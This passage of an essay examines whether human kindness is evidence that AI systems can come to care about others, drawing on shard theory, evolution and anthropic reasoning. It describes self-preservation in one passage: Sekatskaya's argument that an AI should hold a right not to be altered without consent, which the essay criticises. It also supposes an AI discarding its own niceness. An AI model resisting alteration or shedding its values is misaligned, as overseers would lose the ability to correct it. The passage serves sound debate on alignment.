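Their other successful scheme selected agents by how many apples they got for themselves, as natural selection would, but it depended on a matchmaker that put cooperators together. Evolution has no matchmaker, though animals that live near their relatives or leave bad partners get some of the same effect. The simulated matchmaker was also unusually reliable. In Cleanup, it counted the steps each agent had spent cleaning, which a cheat couldn't fake.

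## What does the human case show about minds unlike ours?

Most of the simulated agents that helped their partners did so because a researcher had included the partner's welfare in their reward. People are still the best example of minds that came to care about others without anyone designing them to. AI researchers disagree sharply about whether this example is evidence about minds with a different body, history and upbringing.

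### Minds that already care

In 2022 Turner and Pope, who proposed shard theory, complained that researchers who want to build well-meaning machines rarely study people. One of the field's standard puzzles is how to make a machine that wants there to be more diamonds. Researchers had tackled it with idealised agents like AIXI, without knowing whether anyone could make such an agent want diamonds. But some people do want diamonds, so there must be an explanation of how they came to want them, even if nobody has worked it out yet.

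Turner and Pope compare humans to computers left behind by an alien. In their thought experiment, the alien says its species solved this sort of problem long ago by building computers out of protein, giving them crude rewards for things like sugar, and letting them learn. Some of the computers ended up with values much like ours. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for cleverer machines, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind. Turner and Pope think many researchers should then make studying them their top priority. Evolution, unlike the aliens, had no purpose, but we can study humans all the same.

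Turner and Pope argue, roughly, that people are the only general intelligences anyone has been able to study, and that many people care about others. This caring develops as people learn, so at least one learning process produces minds that care. The human case therefore shows that caring is possible and gives researchers a place to look for a mechanism. It doesn't show that intelligence usually leads to caring, and they explicitly decline to argue that machines will probably be kind because people often are.

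Machines might become kind without the selection that made people kind, although some critics object that machines will never go through it. Selection gave birds flight, but people built aeroplanes without it. The same principles keep birds and cargo planes in the air, even though no bird can lift a ton.

The comparison with bird flight is a good reason to study people, but it benefits from hindsight. Inventors spent centuries trying to fly by flapping artificial wings. Until somebody understood lift, nobody could tell that the shape of a bird's wing was essential and the flapping wasn't. Researchers who study kindness can't yet tell which human features are essential to it.

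On the podcast AXRP, Pope explains why he would copy the process that produces human values instead of writing the values down. Nobody has a complete list of human values, so he thinks copying the process is more likely to capture the ones we would forget. He compares this to reproducing a painting. A printed photograph gets the colours almost exactly right but leaves out the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. A painter who copies it by hand gets the colours slightly wrong but reproduces some of the texture, even if nobody asked for it. This only works if the copy includes the right parts of the process, since a painter who used watercolours would also lose the texture.

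### Kindness as an accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, think human kindness was a lucky accident. They explain why in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Like Millidge, Yudkowsky and Soares think people wince at a stranger's crushed toe because they understand others partly with the same machinery they use to understand themselves. But they guess that this began with tribal politics, when our ancestors needed to predict which companions would betray them. Because their brains were so alike, they could do this by imagining themselves in a companion's place. This imagining wasn't completely separate from their own feelings, so imagining a companion's pain hurt them a little.

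A machine can't take this shortcut, because it starts out without toes, pain or anything much like a human brain. It has to learn about people as things unlike itself. Robot arms work well without soft skin or blood, though someone who had only seen biological arms might expect them to need both.

Yudkowsky and Soares think family love, friendship and romance blurred into general goodwill because these feelings evolved before our ancestors were clever enough to work out explicitly whom to help. Aliens who became good at arithmetic before they formed large groups might care a lot about relatives who shared 50% of their genes, less about those who shared 12.5%, and not at all about strangers.

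Human brains may also have needed particular ideas to develop their moral values. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made everyone played an important part in ending slavery. They don't expect good results from raising an AI like a child, because a species with different brains would have reacted differently to the same sermons. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think kindness is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI than in an alien species.

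In an earlier essay, *niceness is unnatural*, Soares acknowledges some evidence against his view. Sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, and people can often tell who really cares about them, so perhaps caring is a common way for a young mind to succeed among others. But he thinks kindness spread because it won our ancestors allies, and that a mind could win allies in other ways, such as by having a record of honesty or being easy for others to read.

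Even minds that adopted some of their allies' goals could do so very differently from humans. They might lose patience sooner or notice different kinds of cheating, and the result might not look like kindness to us. Soares also worries about how a mind might change when it examines itself. An AI might notice that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed something similar might decide to care about distant people too, while the AI might conclude that its niceness was a mistake and get rid of it.

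These arguments challenge the claim that caring is usual. They don't show that a machine can't care, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are probably other routes to universal kindness.

The part of the explanation about primate politics is doubtful. Rats and grey parrots help one another without a history of primate politics, although it is unclear whether they do so out of concern. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the development they describe may have begun long before primates.

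A mind may not need to feel physical pain to care about pain in others. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had been born unable to feel pain. They judged pain from other people's faces about as well as anybody else, though they underestimated how much an injury hurt when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. So a mind can recognise pain it has never felt. But the study mostly tested whether people recognised pain, not whether they cared about it, and the participants had plenty of other unpleasant feelings to draw on.

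If Byrnes is right that spillover from self to others soon fades, a machine's lack of an inborn social reward matters more than its lack of a primate childhood. Engineers can supply only the reward. But if they rewarded the machine directly for other people's welfare, its concern for them would be designed.

The claim about Christianity is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history without it. Christians kept slaves for many centuries, so their belief in equal souls was not enough by itself to make them reject slavery. Similar ideas arose elsewhere. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care about everyone impartially, though he appealed to the will of Heaven, so religion may have been important there too. Buddhists taught compassion for all living things without believing that a creator had made them.

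Culture does seem to matter, though. In *A Better Ape*, the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that people passed on moral norms through culture, not genes. If so, a machine without any culture would lack those norms, but one that learned from human culture might acquire some of them without human genes.

### Is training more like evolution or childhood?

Yudkowsky has also used evolution to argue that training a mind very hard towards a goal may fail to give it that goal. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception.

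Pope thinks childhood is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because childhood and training both directly change the connections in a network, while evolution only changes the genes that help to build one.

| | What changes | What guides the changes | Where the guidance comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes | Which individuals leave descendants | Nobody chose it |
| Childhood | Connections in a brain | Inborn rewards and errors in prediction | Evolution, through the genes |
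| AI training | Connections in an artificial network | Rewards and errors in prediction | Engineers |

He also thinks evolution never had a chance to make people want genetic fitness for its own sake. No Stone Age human had the concept, so there was no such desire for selection to favour. People learn early what dogs and friends are, and they come to care about things of that kind. Contraception is therefore weak evidence about whether a learner could come to care about something it does have a concept of, such as other people.

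Pope once estimated that about 60% of our evidence about how training shapes values should come from human learning and 4% from evolution, with the rest coming from areas such as economics and machine learning. He later shifted much of that weight to machine-learning results, which are more direct evidence about machines than human learning or evolution.

The last column of the table is a problem for the comparison with childhood. A child's rewards evolved over a very long time, whereas engineers have to find rewards that will do the same job. If they try different rewards and keep the ones that produce the best-behaved systems, the search looks more like evolution than like childhood.

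Pope replies that the rewards can't need to be very precise. People born blind lack every inborn reward that depends on sight, yet they grow up with ordinary human values, which is good evidence that no particular visual reward is essential. But blind babies still hear voices and enjoy being held. And some people with all their senses and loving parents grow up caring very little about anybody. Some parts of the process may be easy to replace and others not.

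Pope also argues that once we know a person's rewards, learning process and experiences, evolutionary history adds nothing to our understanding of that person's values. But nobody has a complete account of how these produce human concern for others. Researchers are still looking for the reward that makes another person's suffering feel bad, and until they find it, evolution remains one of the few clues to what it might be.

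### Eight billion people, one species

Another reason Pope prefers childhood as a comparison is that it provides far more examples. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have grown up, each with slightly different genes and experiences.

For some questions, that really is a lot of evidence. Researchers who want to know how neglect affects concern for others can compare children from Romanian institutions with children from foster families. For the question of how often minds *in general* learn to care, it is far less, because people all have human brains and very similar rewards. Statisticians have a formula for observations that resemble each other because of something they share:

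*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of observations and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all the same. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten people count as about 1.8 independent observations, and eight billion people count as 2. If *ρ* is 0.1, eight billion people count as 10. Nobody knows the value of *ρ* for human concern, but the effective number of observations never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many people we add.

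People who lack some typical human capacities are especially informative because they can show whether concern for others depends on those capacities. We can learn more about this from a few people born blind or unable to feel pain than from another million typical people. Animals that evolved helpful behavior separately from humans would be even more informative if we could tell whether they cared about those they helped.

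Pope accepts that humans represent only a tiny region of possible minds, and replies that our evolutionary history represents an even smaller one. That may make human learning a better sample than our evolutionary history, but it is still a narrow one.

### Parents, pets and pigs

Most adults live among people who could retaliate if treated badly. An advanced machine might eventually be far more powerful than anyone it dealt with, so it matters whether concern for others persists when one side is much more powerful.

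Parental love is the most encouraging case, since most parents love their baby even though it is completely in their power. But natural selection strongly favours parental love because children share their parents' genes, as Hamilton's rule shows, and no machine will be related to us in that way.

Pets are a better test because they aren't relatives either. People pay for their cats' operations and grieve when the cats die. Some vegans report that animals matter to them as much as human children do, which suggests that parental feelings can extend far beyond one's own children. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years to be good company, and they usually choose which pets to take home. A powerful machine might likewise be fond of some people, chosen in a way we might not like.

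Farm animals are the discouraging case. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them after short and unpleasant lives. Most people who eat bacon would be upset to watch a pig suffer. But they don't see the pigs, they like bacon, and their concern is too weak to change what they buy. A machine that felt about us as most people feel about pigs would have some concern for our welfare, but that concern wouldn't do us much good.

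Defenders of the argument from humans reply that engineers need to make only one machine that cares about weaker beings, not a whole civilisation that does, so they should study the people who already care. This is a fair point about what is possible, but those people have hardly ever held enough power to test whether they would still care, and nearly all of them grew up weaker than the adults around them. One defender agreed that a person who had always been able to destroy any opponent would probably not care much about others.

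Vulnerability may also help explain why people support norms that protect the weak. A healthy man could fall ill next year, so he has a selfish reason to want a rule that everybody counts equally. Once people accept the rule, it can also protect those who have been ill all their lives. A mind that never expected to become weak would have much less reason to support such a rule.

### The most caring person in a thousand

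Yudkowsky and Soares regard the differences between people's values as a bad sign, because engineers want a process that gives the same result every time. Pope finds the differences encouraging, because they suggest that whatever makes people care can be strengthened. Both could be right, because variation is useful if we can examine minds before choosing one, but dangerous if we have to trust our lives to one we haven't examined.

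Pope measures selection in bits, where one bit cuts a group in half. If you start with 1,024 people and keep the more caring half ten times, one person is left. Finding the most caring person in 1,000 therefore takes about 10 bits, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97. Pope thinks that is very little selection for such a large improvement over the average person. He adds that if human concern were already at its limit, people would hardly differ in how caring they are.

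But the 10 bits measure how much selecting you did, not how much concern you got. Finding the person with the longest little finger in 1,000 also takes 10 bits. More selection brings smaller and smaller gains, too. If concern follows a bell curve, the gains look like this:

| Most caring person in | Bits of selection | Approximate distance above average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 |
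| 1 million | 20 | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 6.0 |

Choosing from a fixed population also can't produce anybody more caring than its most caring member. Breeding or redesign sometimes can, but we can't infer how far from the existing variation. Plant breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896 and raised the oil content from about 5% to more than 20%, far beyond anything in the original crop. Racehorses also varied to begin with, and their breeders have been at least as determined, yet Secretariat's 1973 Kentucky Derby record still stood 50 years later. Pope's argument shows that the average person isn't as caring as a human can be, but not whether concern could be raised far beyond the existing human range, like the oil content of maize, or may be near its limit, like the speed of racehorses.

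It also assumes we can tell who cares most. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a con artist who fakes concern perfectly and gets the top score on any test. A random group of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one con artist, so the top scorer will often be a con artist.

### Could artificial agents converge on morality?

Penguins and seals evolved flippers separately because both had to swim, and anteaters and pangolins separately evolved long snouts and sticky tongues for eating ants. One participant in *moral realism*, an online discussion that gives these examples, expects some convergence in morality too but thinks people often overstate it. If the problems of living together have similar solutions everywhere, caring about others might be common, at least among social minds.

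The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues in *Against Coercion* (2026) that moral values can emerge without explicit design. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. She thinks artificial agents could pick up a moral sense from human writing and training, or develop one because cooperation requires it. But this works only if cooperation keeps benefiting everyone involved.

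An AI that could rewrite itself would also have to choose to keep its moral sense. Sekatskaya compares this to being offered a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you caring about babies. Most people would refuse it even for a reward, because they care about babies now. She thinks an AI that really identified with its values would refuse too, provided people recognised it as an agent with rights, including a right not to be altered without its consent. Without that recognition, she argues, the AI would see morality as a tool for suppressing it and have good reason to get rid of its moral sense.

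The pill example is a good answer to the worry that every clever mind would delete its conscience. It explains how a mind keeps its concern for others, but not how it acquires that concern. An indifferent mind could refuse a compassion pill for the same reason. Granting an AI the right not to be altered is also risky early on, since it would protect the AI's bad values as well as its good ones.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes another possible route to convergence, in a game where players can read each other's strategies. Players do best by rewarding strategies that are recognisably fair and punishing greedy ones, while those that never cooperate get none of the benefits. The paper suggests that this strategy could become a norm among intelligences that arose independently. But a completely selfish player would also adopt it, so the game supports convergence in prosocial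 behaviour but leaves open whether the players would have moral motives. Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherers don't settle this, because the researchers gave them their motives.

Cooperation can also fail when both sides would gain from it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares humans and AI to two hunters who can catch a stag only together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each gets 4 if they hunt the stag together. A hunter who goes after hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that a hunter's partner turns up, hunting the stag yields 4*p* on average, which is better than 2 only if *p* is above one half. Whether the two keep cooperating or keep chasing hares therefore depends on whether they trust each other.

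The paper argues that current AI development meets none of the conditions for such trust. Even developers can't see what their systems are trying to achieve, and the systems have no reason to think people are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with people who break an agreement.

Greater power makes the problem worse. If one hunter can get 3.8 by catching hares alone, the partner has to be at least 95% reliable to be worth joining. If the hunter can get more than 4 alone, even a perfectly reliable partner isn't worth joining. A machine that could do nearly everything better without us would be in this position, unless it also cared about us. A society of such machines might still need rules for dealing with one another, but those rules needn't cover people. Human groups have often had strict laws against killing a neighbour while going to war with people in the next valley.

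## Does the fact that we are the ones asking weaken the evidence?

Humans are the main example of undesigned morality, but humans also chose that example, and perhaps only a species with moral motives could have chosen it. If species without moral motives never study the origins of morality, everyone who studies the subject will belong to a moral species, whether such species are common or extremely rare.

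This objection relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because an observer had to exist, or be of a certain kind, to collect the evidence. People often confuse it with two other problems. One is survivorship, where societies full of ruinous behaviour collapse, so the remaining ones look fairly decent. The other is self-assessment, where we use human values to judge that human values are good.

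A hypothetical visitor from Mars would help to separate three possible biases in the human evidence. Her existence wouldn't depend on human morality, so observer selection wouldn't affect her, as long as she would have come here whether or not that morality had developed. She would judge us by Martian values, so we wouldn't be assessing ourselves. But she would still see only the societies that had survived.

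Observer selection and survivorship are problems for the claim that moral motives *usually* arise in intelligent minds, but not for the claim that they *can* arise without design, which a single case is enough to establish.

### Societies that last

During the Second World War, engineers counted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to put it where those aircraft had no holes. Sandberg explains in *Observer selection effects* that the planes hit in those places hadn't come back.

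Societies may be like those planes. In an online discussion about whether humans are an encouraging example for AI, one critic argued that a society where terrible behaviour was common wouldn't last, if it ever got started, so we shouldn't be surprised that such behaviour is fairly rare. The critic's claim was that these societies hardly ever exist, whether or not anyone is around to notice, and the critic denied that this was reasoning about observers in any interesting sense.

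This is a good reason not to give much weight to the fact that most people don't rob their neighbours. Most people have selfish reasons to behave well, and a well-policed society of selfish people might look much the same. The critic suggested looking at what people do when nobody can punish them. That is hard to study, partly because people who arrange to escape all consequences may not be typical. The anonymous dictator games come fairly close, and most of those players gave nothing. But most of the people who felt concern for Elaine offered to take her electric shocks when they could have walked away, and a society can last without anyone doing that.

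Survivorship also explains less than it first seems to. Many societies kept slaves and massacred their neighbours and still lasted for centuries, so the need to survive can't be the main reason why anyone is kind to outsiders, for example by donating to UNICEF. Survivorship also only filters out what fails to last, so something else has to produce the decent behaviour that remains.

### Marking our own work

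The same critic complained that people who find the human case encouraging would do so whatever humans were like. If a good trait such as empathy is common, they say human development worked. If a bad trait such as psychopathy is rare, they say it mostly worked. If boundless compassion is rare, they say nobody was expecting saints, and if selfishness is common, they call it normal. The critic compared this to a magician who looks at the card you picked and then says it was the one he wanted you to pick.

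The critic's opponent replied that brain research and machine learning also provide evidence about how values form, so we aren't just looking at human behaviour and approving of it. That is a fair reply about how people come to have their values, but it doesn't show that the process hit a target. We would still be inferring the target from the results, and Darwin's bee-people could do the same and be just as pleased with how their own history turned out.

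Philosophers call a more developed version of this worry the evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

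In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. It shaped our values by favouring those that led to more descendants, whether or not they were correct. Sharon Street argues that if moral truths don't depend on what anybody thinks, our values are extremely unlikely to match them. Joyce argues that we can explain moral beliefs by an inborn capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, without supposing that any of them are true.

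Dale and Saad describe these arguments as extremely controversial. Some philosophers object that the arguments would undermine many other beliefs too. Others think that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as facts about etiquette do, so evolution's influence on those attitudes is no reason to doubt our moral beliefs.

Some debunkers target only part of morality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. However, if the UNICEF donor's generosity comes from an ancient readiness to help whoever was nearby, impartial concern has an evolutionary explanation too.

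Debunking is a serious problem for anyone who claims that evolution gave people the *right* values. It matters less for the psychological question of whether people care about others for the others' sake. A non-human researcher who thought compassion was harmful could have run the same experiments Batson used to test for it.

Self-assessment is a bigger problem for the part of moral motivation that concerns norms. If any norm counts, the bee-people qualify, and so does almost any other social creature that can follow rules. We could count only good norms, but then we would have to decide which ones are good, and we would again be assessing ourselves.

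### Picking yourself at random

Observer selection is harder to assess because philosophers disagree about what you can infer from being the one making an observation.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the same problem in some writers' argument that human engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces intelligence. In a big enough universe, intelligence would still evolve somewhere, and all the beings who had it would see that evolution had produced it on their planet.

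They introduce the two leading approaches to such problems with a story about a coin. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which is some set of observers that includes you. Suppose the class is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. So if you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails.

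According to the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers are in your position. Before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it puts 100 times as many people in rooms like yours. If your number turns out to be low, the two are equally likely, because ten people would see a low number either way.

Bostrom proposed self-sampling partly to deal with "freak observers", as *Anthropic Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. In a vast enough universe, a black hole somewhere will probably emit a brain having any given experience, so no observation could count against any theory of a vast universe. Self-sampling treats you as a random observer. You are then probably not one of the freaks, and your observations can count for or against such theories again.

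In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) describes a picture of self-indication in which God pulls people out of an enormous hat of possible people. The more often he reaches in, the more likely you are to be pulled out. Carlsmith thinks the picture has problems, such as what happens if the hat contains infinitely many people, but he still prefers self-indication.

### A universe full of species

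Suppose a universe contains a huge number of intelligent species, all equally populous. Moral motives arise in 90% of these species if they are common, and in 1% if they are rare. You start out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, then take into account that you belong to a moral species that asks where morality comes from.

If all species ask this question, 90% of those who ask are moral on the hypothesis that morality is common, and 1% on the hypothesis that it is rare. Self-sampling from everyone who asks therefore favours the common hypothesis by 90 to 1. If only moral species ask, 100% of those who ask are moral on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the human case favours neither hypothesis.

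In one intermediate case, amoral species ask a tenth as often as moral ones. If moral motives are common, so that 900 of 1,000 species are moral, the 100 amoral species together ask as often as 10 moral ones would, and about 98.9% of those who ask are moral (900 out of 910). If moral motives are rare, so that only 10 of the 1,000 are moral, the 990 amoral species ask as often as 99 moral ones would, and about 9.2% of those who ask are moral (10 out of 109). The first percentage is about 11 times the second.

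The self-indication assumption gives the same answer every time, because the beings in your position are always the moral ones who ask this question. There are 90 times as many of them if moral motives are common as there are if moral motives are rare.

| How often amoral species ask | Self-sampling from everyone who asks | Self-sampling from all intelligent beings | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
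| As often as moral species | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Half as often | 48 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| A tenth as often | 11 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| A hundredth as often | 2 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Never | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

The third column uses a wider reference class, in which you might have been any intelligent being, including an amoral one who never asked. Finding that you are a moral being who asks is then 90 times as likely if moral motives are common as if they are rare. If the class contains only moral beings who ask, the ratio is 1 to 1 in every row, even if amoral species ask just as often.

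Carlsmith gives a simpler case where the answer depends on the reference class. God tosses a coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You wake up as a human. The chance of heads is 1 in 11 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 1 in 2 if they don't.

A wider class restores the evidence only if it includes many amoral beings. Suppose amoral species live in small bands and have only a thousandth as many members as moral species. Most intelligent beings are then moral on both hypotheses, so sampling from all intelligent beings gives a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

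It also matters why amoral species don't ask. If they build observatories and universities but find morality dull, it seems wrong to leave them out of the reference class, because they could have examined their own motives and would have found none of the concern for others that we find in ours. A better reference class is everyone able to study where their own motives came from, whether or not they are interested. The human case would then be worthless only if amoral species were unable to build a civilisation.

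### Deer and presumptuous philosophers

Both assumptions have consequences that are hard to accept. Self-sampling requires a reference class, and nobody has a convincing rule for choosing one. It also seems to make the present depend on the future, as Bostrom (2001) showed with thought experiments about backward causation and psychic powers.

In one of Bostrom's cases, Adam and Eve decide to have children unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of a deer is one in 10,000. Suppose that if they have children, two billion people will eventually live. The chance that a randomly chosen person is Adam or Eve would then be one in a billion. If the deer comes, they will be the only people who ever live, so a randomly chosen person is certain to be one of them. On self-sampling, they should therefore be about 100,000 times more confident that the deer will come than that it won't,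 but surely their plans about children can't make a deer appear.

The doomsday argument is similar. Sandberg points out that about 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity spreads to the stars and a billion billion people live in total, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is one in ten million. On self-sampling, this is a reason to expect that humanity won't reach that total.

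Self-indication avoids the doomsday argument but has its own problem, the Presumptuous Philosopher. In this thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run the deciding experiment, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

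Shulman and Bostrom describe an equally presumptuous bet. Suppose scientific evidence suggested that intelligence was a trillion trillion times more likely to be extremely hard to evolve than not. Someone who accepted self-indication should still happily risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that it isn't extremely hard. If they had initially given any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us, they would also have to be certain that there are.

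Carlsmith thinks the objections to self-sampling are worse than those to self-indication, and that we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. But self-indication gives 90 to 1 odds for moral motives by the same kind of reasoning that leads the philosopher to advise cancelling the experiment, so anyone who distrusts that advice should also distrust those odds.

Someone who can't decide between self-indication and self-sampling might give them equal weight. If only moral species ask, self-indication makes the common hypothesis about 99% likely, and self-sampling from those who ask leaves it at 50%. The average is about 74%, or odds of roughly 3 to 1. This is a crude way to handle a philosophical disagreement, but it shows that observer selection can greatly weaken the human evidence without eliminating it.

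### Volcanoes and Martians

Many people reach the objection from a simpler idea, that what we found isn't evidence because we couldn't have found anything else. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this reasoning is mistaken in the case of natural disasters.

The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past events that nobody could discover, because they would have killed every potential observer. Sandberg is among those who think this shadow makes the world look safer than it is. Suppose that in every age there is a 50% chance that a supervolcano erupts, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. Survivors will typically find eruptions in only about one age in 11, so the real rate is 5.5 times the one they see. They see so few because more eruptions would probably have killed them.

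Thomas accepts this arithmetic, but points out that survivors don't start out knowing the real rate. They have to estimate it, and their own survival is part of the evidence. Suppose that life has lasted for 22 ages and that geologists find two eruptions, which is one age in 11:

| | If the real rate is 1 in 2 | If the real rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 22 ages | 2 in a million | 15% | The lower, by about 79,000 to 1 |
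| Chance of exactly two eruptions, given that life survived | 28% | 2% | The higher, by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | | | The lower, by about 5,000 to 1 |

If we include both the top and middle rows, the historical record is about as good a guide to the rate of eruptions as a series of coin tosses is to the coin's bias. People who worry about the shadow focus on the middle row and neglect the top one.

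Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no such danger. Jill could have discovered that a volcano had wiped out life on Earth, but Jack couldn't. But they know the same facts about Earth's history, so Thomas thinks they should make the same estimate. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have. It doesn't matter in itself whether they could have had different evidence.

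If he is right, we can't dismiss the human case just because we couldn't have found ourselves to be amoral. But the evidence is still weaker than 90 to 1, because Jill was going to look at Earth whatever had happened there. Another of Thomas's examples shows why this matters. David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. If he picks ten young people who follow the diet and they all live to 100, he has good evidence that it is. If he instead looks for ten centenarians who follow it, their age is almost no evidence.

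Now suppose Jill had found Earth by scanning the sky for radio signals, and that only moral species build transmitters. She would have found a moral species whether such species were common or rare. In a universe with many inhabited planets, we have to decide whether Earth is like someone David picked in youth or like one of his centenarians. We are considering Earth only because it produced us, which makes it seem more like a centenarian. But it is also a particular planet where evolution could have gone differently, which makes it seem more like someone picked in youth. This is much the same disagreement as the one about reference classes, and Thomas acknowledges that his own argument also depends on some disputed choices about how to handle chances.

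### Could an amoral species build a city?

The strongest form of the objection requires that amoral species never produce anybody who could study where their motives came from. Joyce's idea that morality evolved to foster cooperation gives this some support. A city depends on millions of small acts of honesty that nobody checks. Suppose a thief gains 100 from a theft, and the police catch one thief in 20. If people are purely selfish and care only about their average gain, they will steal unless the punishment is worse than losing 2,000. A selfish police officer would also take a bribe to ignore the theft, so somebody has to watch the police, and the same problem arises with whoever does that.

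Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants the others to obey the law, so they all have a reason to support institutions that make everyone obey it. Reciprocity and reputation would help too. A nation of devils would probably spend far more on locks and inspectors than we do, which might slow its science without preventing it.

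Childhood may be a bigger obstacle than crime. People can do science because they spend many years learning from adults, who feed them in the meantime. If parents in a species felt nothing for their young, the children would have to look after themselves, as young octopuses do, and it is hard to see how they would learn physics. But even if every civilisation needs devoted parents, it may not need people who care about strangers.

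Social insects suggest another route. Leafcutter ants farm fungus in nests of millions, without any moral motives that we know of. If a species like that became intelligent, its members might work for the colony as automatically as we breathe. They might also become devoted to it, and then we would have to decide whether that devotion counts as moral motivation.

A mind could also ask this question without belonging to a species that built its own civilisation. People with psychopathic traits can study moral psychology, although they live in societies that other people sustain. An artificial mind could do the same without sharing its makers' concern for others. Such minds might eventually outnumber their makers, and then many of those asking would be amoral even if only moral species ever built civilisations.

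Nobody has seen an amoral civilisation, so all of this is speculation. But saying that amoral species would never ask the question is a very strong claim about minds we know nothing about. The first few exceptions also matter most, since the ratio doubles from 1:1 to 2:1 if amoral species ask even a hundredth as often as moral ones.

### Evidence that survives

Shulman and Bostrom point out that observer selection hides the difficulty only of things that observers need. Observers like us could have evolved without echolocating bats, for example. Suppose that echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us, and that we initially consider these equally likely. Since it exists on Earth, we should conclude that 100% is 100 times as likely as 1%, even if we use self-sampling.

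Some parts of human morality may be more like echolocation than like intelligence, in that a species could ask this question without them. A civilisation needs its members to cooperate, but it probably doesn't need them to send money to distant strangers or pay for a cat's operation. So the fact that some people do these things is better evidence than the fact that people get along with their neighbours. But it mainly shows how far concern can spread in a species that already has some, not how often concern first arises.

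Lineages that evolved separately also provide evidence that survives the objection. Any trait that observers need must have evolved in their own ancestors, but it didn't have to evolve again in another lineage. If grey parrots really care about the neighbours they give tokens to, that would count against the idea that caring is a rare fluke.

Even so, two lineages can evolve the same trait because both inherited a lucky feature from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins, which were already present in the common ancestor of animals with eyes. Some obscure feature of an early vertebrate might likewise have made concern for others easy to evolve in both parrots and people, and that feature might never appear on most planets. No second species on Earth has built a civilisation, but this also tells us little, because humans may have prevented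 it by taking over the planet first.

Timing provides a different kind of clue, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if they succeed. Some of the locks would normally take much longer than an hour. In successful attempts, each of these hard locks takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end.

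Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If our evolution required several hard steps, meaning steps that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, those steps were probably hundreds of millions of years apart. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. So if human kindness came from a long series of recent accidents, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, those accidents can't all have been hard steps.

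But this method can't detect luck when several different outcomes could each have happened quickly. Early humans might have found one of several ways to hold a group together, only one of which involved caring about anybody. Which one they found could have been a matter of luck, even if they found it quickly.

Observer selection has much less effect on comparisons between people. It may guarantee that enough people are moral to keep a civilisation going, but it doesn't determine which people they are. The Romanian children who went to foster families and those who stayed in institutions grew up in the same society, so observer selection can't explain why the boys in foster care became less callous. We can't observe a mix of people that would have destroyed society, but within the range we do observe, these comparisons are good evidence about what makes humans more or less caring.

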